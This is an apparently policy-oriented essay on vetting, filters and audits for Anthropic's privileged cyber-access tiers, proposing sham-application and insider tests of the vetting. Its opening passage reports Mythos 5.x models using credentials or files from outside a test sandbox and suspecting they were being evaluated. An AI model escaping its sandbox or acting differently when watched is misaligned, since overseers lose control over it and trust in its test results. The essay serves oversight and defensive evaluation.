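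Another test of Mythos 5.2 is relevant to privileged customers, though it concerns the model's conduct more than any attacker's. Anthropic ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), most of which it could solve only by escaping. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. That is reassuring for an honest penetration tester whose agent might stray outside its limits, as agents did in the July 2026 incidents. The result is less reassuring than it looks, because both 5.2 models said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

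The clearest test of the filters on a privileged tier is still Anthropic's own run on CyScenarioBench, in which Defense Access blocked most attacks and Red Team Access blocked none. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic used a run without any safeguards to represent Specialized Access. If that tier keeps a few blocks, this run couldn't show whether they work.

Tests elsewhere have mostly measured ability too. SecureBio examined helpful-only copies of GPT-6 Astra with the classifiers off, and the UK AI Security Institute used reduced filtering for its runs in July. These tests show roughly what an impostor would gain from privileged access. In 2025, Anthropic required its capability testers to do some fine-tuning to minimise refusals, and to allow a margin in case someone later modified the model through one of its fine-tuning products. Developers therefore know a fair amount about what is at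 stake if vetting fails, but they have published almost nothing about how often it fails.

### Six questions about Anthropic's tiers

The table covers six questions about each Anthropic arrangement. A test counts as an attack if it targeted the tier's filters, monitoring or vetting, so a test of the model's ability alone doesn't count. "Not found" means no public answer turned up, though an internal one may exist.

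| Arrangement | Admission rules public? | Number of members known? | Attacked in a test? | By an outsider? | Results published? | Removals or misuse reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Yes, in detail | Not found | Filters only | Not found | Yes | Not found |
| Red Team Access | Yes, in detail | Not found | Filters only | Not found | Yes | Not found |
| Specialized Access | Partly | Roughly 200 Glasswing members by June; later total not found | Only by a stand-in | Not found | Yes, for the stand-in | Not found |
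| Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing | Partly | About 50 at launch | Not found | Not found | Not found | Unauthorised access, reported by Bloomberg |
| Fable with temporary ZDR | Partly | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) | Partly | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Claude Gov | Partly, much of it through a lawsuit | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

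Anthropic does best on admission rules. The CVP guide is specific enough that applicants can know in advance which documents to gather, and outsiders can spot the weak ones. Specialized Access gets "partly" because the US government's criteria for the joint reviews aren't public. It's also unclear whether the older Glasswing members went through such a review, although CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the review applies to each member of the tier.

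Some CVP members are publicly known, but the total number is harder to find. Lagonsin (2026), in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*, reports one security company's admission in August. *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program* announces another company's admission and presents what the company calls the first public map of how the industry uses the programme. Admission is good advertising for such firms, but a map based on announcements would leave out members that don't publicise theirs, and it can't supply the total needed to calculate a rate of misuse.

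Anthropic doesn't appear to have said how often it has removed CVP members or narrowed their access. It has published a count of the accounts it banned for cyber misuse, so it could presumably count removals by tier too.

A published count of zero could mean that the members are honest or that nobody is looking, and for customers with ZDR it would be hard to rule out the second. The count would be more informative if published with the number of members and the number of alerts that Anthropic investigated.

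Outside researchers repeatedly attacked OpenAI's fine-tuning service and published the results. They could do this because, at least for some models, anyone with an account could buy the service. A vetted tier is not open to them in the same way. Gaining access honestly would not show how the tier handles impostors, and lying to get in would break the terms and possibly the law. Stricter vetting therefore makes assessment more dependent on the developer's permission.

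### How a vetting test could work

The public evidence about how the CVP handles applications is mostly anecdotal. In spring 2026, when the programme had a single level of access, Claude blocked AppSec Santa's writer in the morning, and the programme approved the writer's application that afternoon. Approval within hours suggests a light or partly automated review. But the decision was correct, because the writer was a real researcher applying under a real name, and most of the time the programme needs to make correct decisions quickly.

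To learn whether its reviewers approve impostors, a developer would have to test them with fake applications. It could commission an outside team to apply as invented security firms and record which ones the reviewers approved. The reviewers must not know which applications are fake, and someone else would have to close each account as soon as it opened.

Even a small trial would be worth having because it could expose bad vetting, though it couldn't show that vetting was good. If reviewers approved six of 30 sham applications, the true approval rate for impostors would probably lie between 8% and 39%, and Anthropic would know it had a problem. If they rejected all 30, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, which is far too high for a tier that removes most other safeguards.

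The trial would also measure how much time and money an impostor needs. Because Defense Access checks identity, the testers would have to recruit real volunteers and give them invented jobs. For Red Team Access, they could pose as a small testing firm. To get the required year-old business registration, they would have to wait a year or buy an existing company. The redacted contract might take an afternoon to fake.

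The example based on Clymer and colleagues' equation assumed that getting the account takes two weeks. If a trial found that setting up a convincing front organisation took 14 months and a lot of money, that would be a strong argument for the vetting, even if a few fake customers got through.

Rejected applicants can try again after seven days, so the trial should include repeat attempts. An impostor with a 5% chance each time would have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Reviewers can probably see earlier applications from the same organisation, so the attempts would be far from independent unless the impostor changed names.

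Sham applications have practical problems. Forged documents may be illegal even in a test. The firm that checks identities would have to agree to take part, and so would the US government for Specialized Access. Sham applications would also take up reviewers' time, and Red Team applications already run behind schedule. About a dozen per quarter would be tolerable and would provide a useful sample within a year.

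The other routes to harm are cheaper to test, because they need no false papers:

- **A dishonest insider.** An employee of a willing member firm uses its account against a dummy company set up for the purpose. The testers record whether the developer notices, whether the employer does, and how long it takes. They could repeat the exercise with ordinary logs, with ZDR and with EFS, which would show for the first time how much detection each arrangement gives up.
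- **A stolen credential.** The testers use a member's credentials from an unfamiliar network at an odd hour and wait for someone to react.
- **An over-broad permission.** The developer tries every evaluator's account on every restricted model and checks whether any of them works where it shouldn't. If Bloomberg's account of the April case is right, this would probably have exposed the weakness, and a script could do it overnight.

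### Why so little is public

Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Thieves could use a list of the firms with Red Team Access to choose whose credentials to steal and whose staff to bribe. Customers may also have contracts that forbid disclosure. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact Risk Reports to honour contracts, protect trade secrets or privacy, obey the law, or withhold information that someone could use to cause harm. It has to disclose that a redaction exists and try to give a brief reason.

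These reasons justify withholding members' names, but not the number of members in a tier, which identifies nobody. They don't justify withholding the number of removals either, unless the tier is tiny. The result of a vetting test is the hardest case. If Anthropic announced that one sham firm in five got through, it would encourage criminals to apply before it fixed the problem. A developer could reasonably keep such a result private for some months, show it to an outside reviewer, and publish it once the process had improved.

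The tests may also have been done but their results kept private. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had completed an internal study of how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards, and two months later it introduced the 30-day rule. So the company does study this kind of question, but outsiders can't see the evidence behind its decision.

### Whether audits would reach these tiers

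Anthropic's policy already includes two kinds of outside check, but neither is likely to cover the privileged tiers as things stand. In the first, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to review whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The review deliberately does not assess whether the results were good, so it could confirm that Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time but not that the CVP keeps impostors out.

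The other check is an external review of the substance of the Risk Reports. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see nearly everything, and they publish their comments. This would suit a private vetting result well. But a review is compulsory only when a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. Otherwise, it happens only if Anthropic chooses to have one or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests one.

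Laws will also require audits, in Illinois from 2028. What they can find will depend on the standard auditors use. If auditors check whether a developer follows its own published policy, they can find only breaches of that policy. Under the 2025 clause, an auditor could have asked to see the demonstration of equivalent assurance for each trusted version. Under version 3.4, an auditor could ask whether access controls exist for trusted users, and would find that they do. The policy sets no threshold for hacking, so an auditor might have nothing to check there unless a Risk Report had described the programme.

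An audit of this kind also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer that commits to "appropriate vetting" is much less likely to fail than one that commits to yearly sham applications.

Lawmakers could avoid this by asking developers for specific facts, whatever their policies contain. The most useful would be the number of customers in each tier, how many hold more than one exemption, how many the developer removed and why, and what happened the last time someone tried to gain access under false pretences. A developer could give an auditor all of this without naming any customers.
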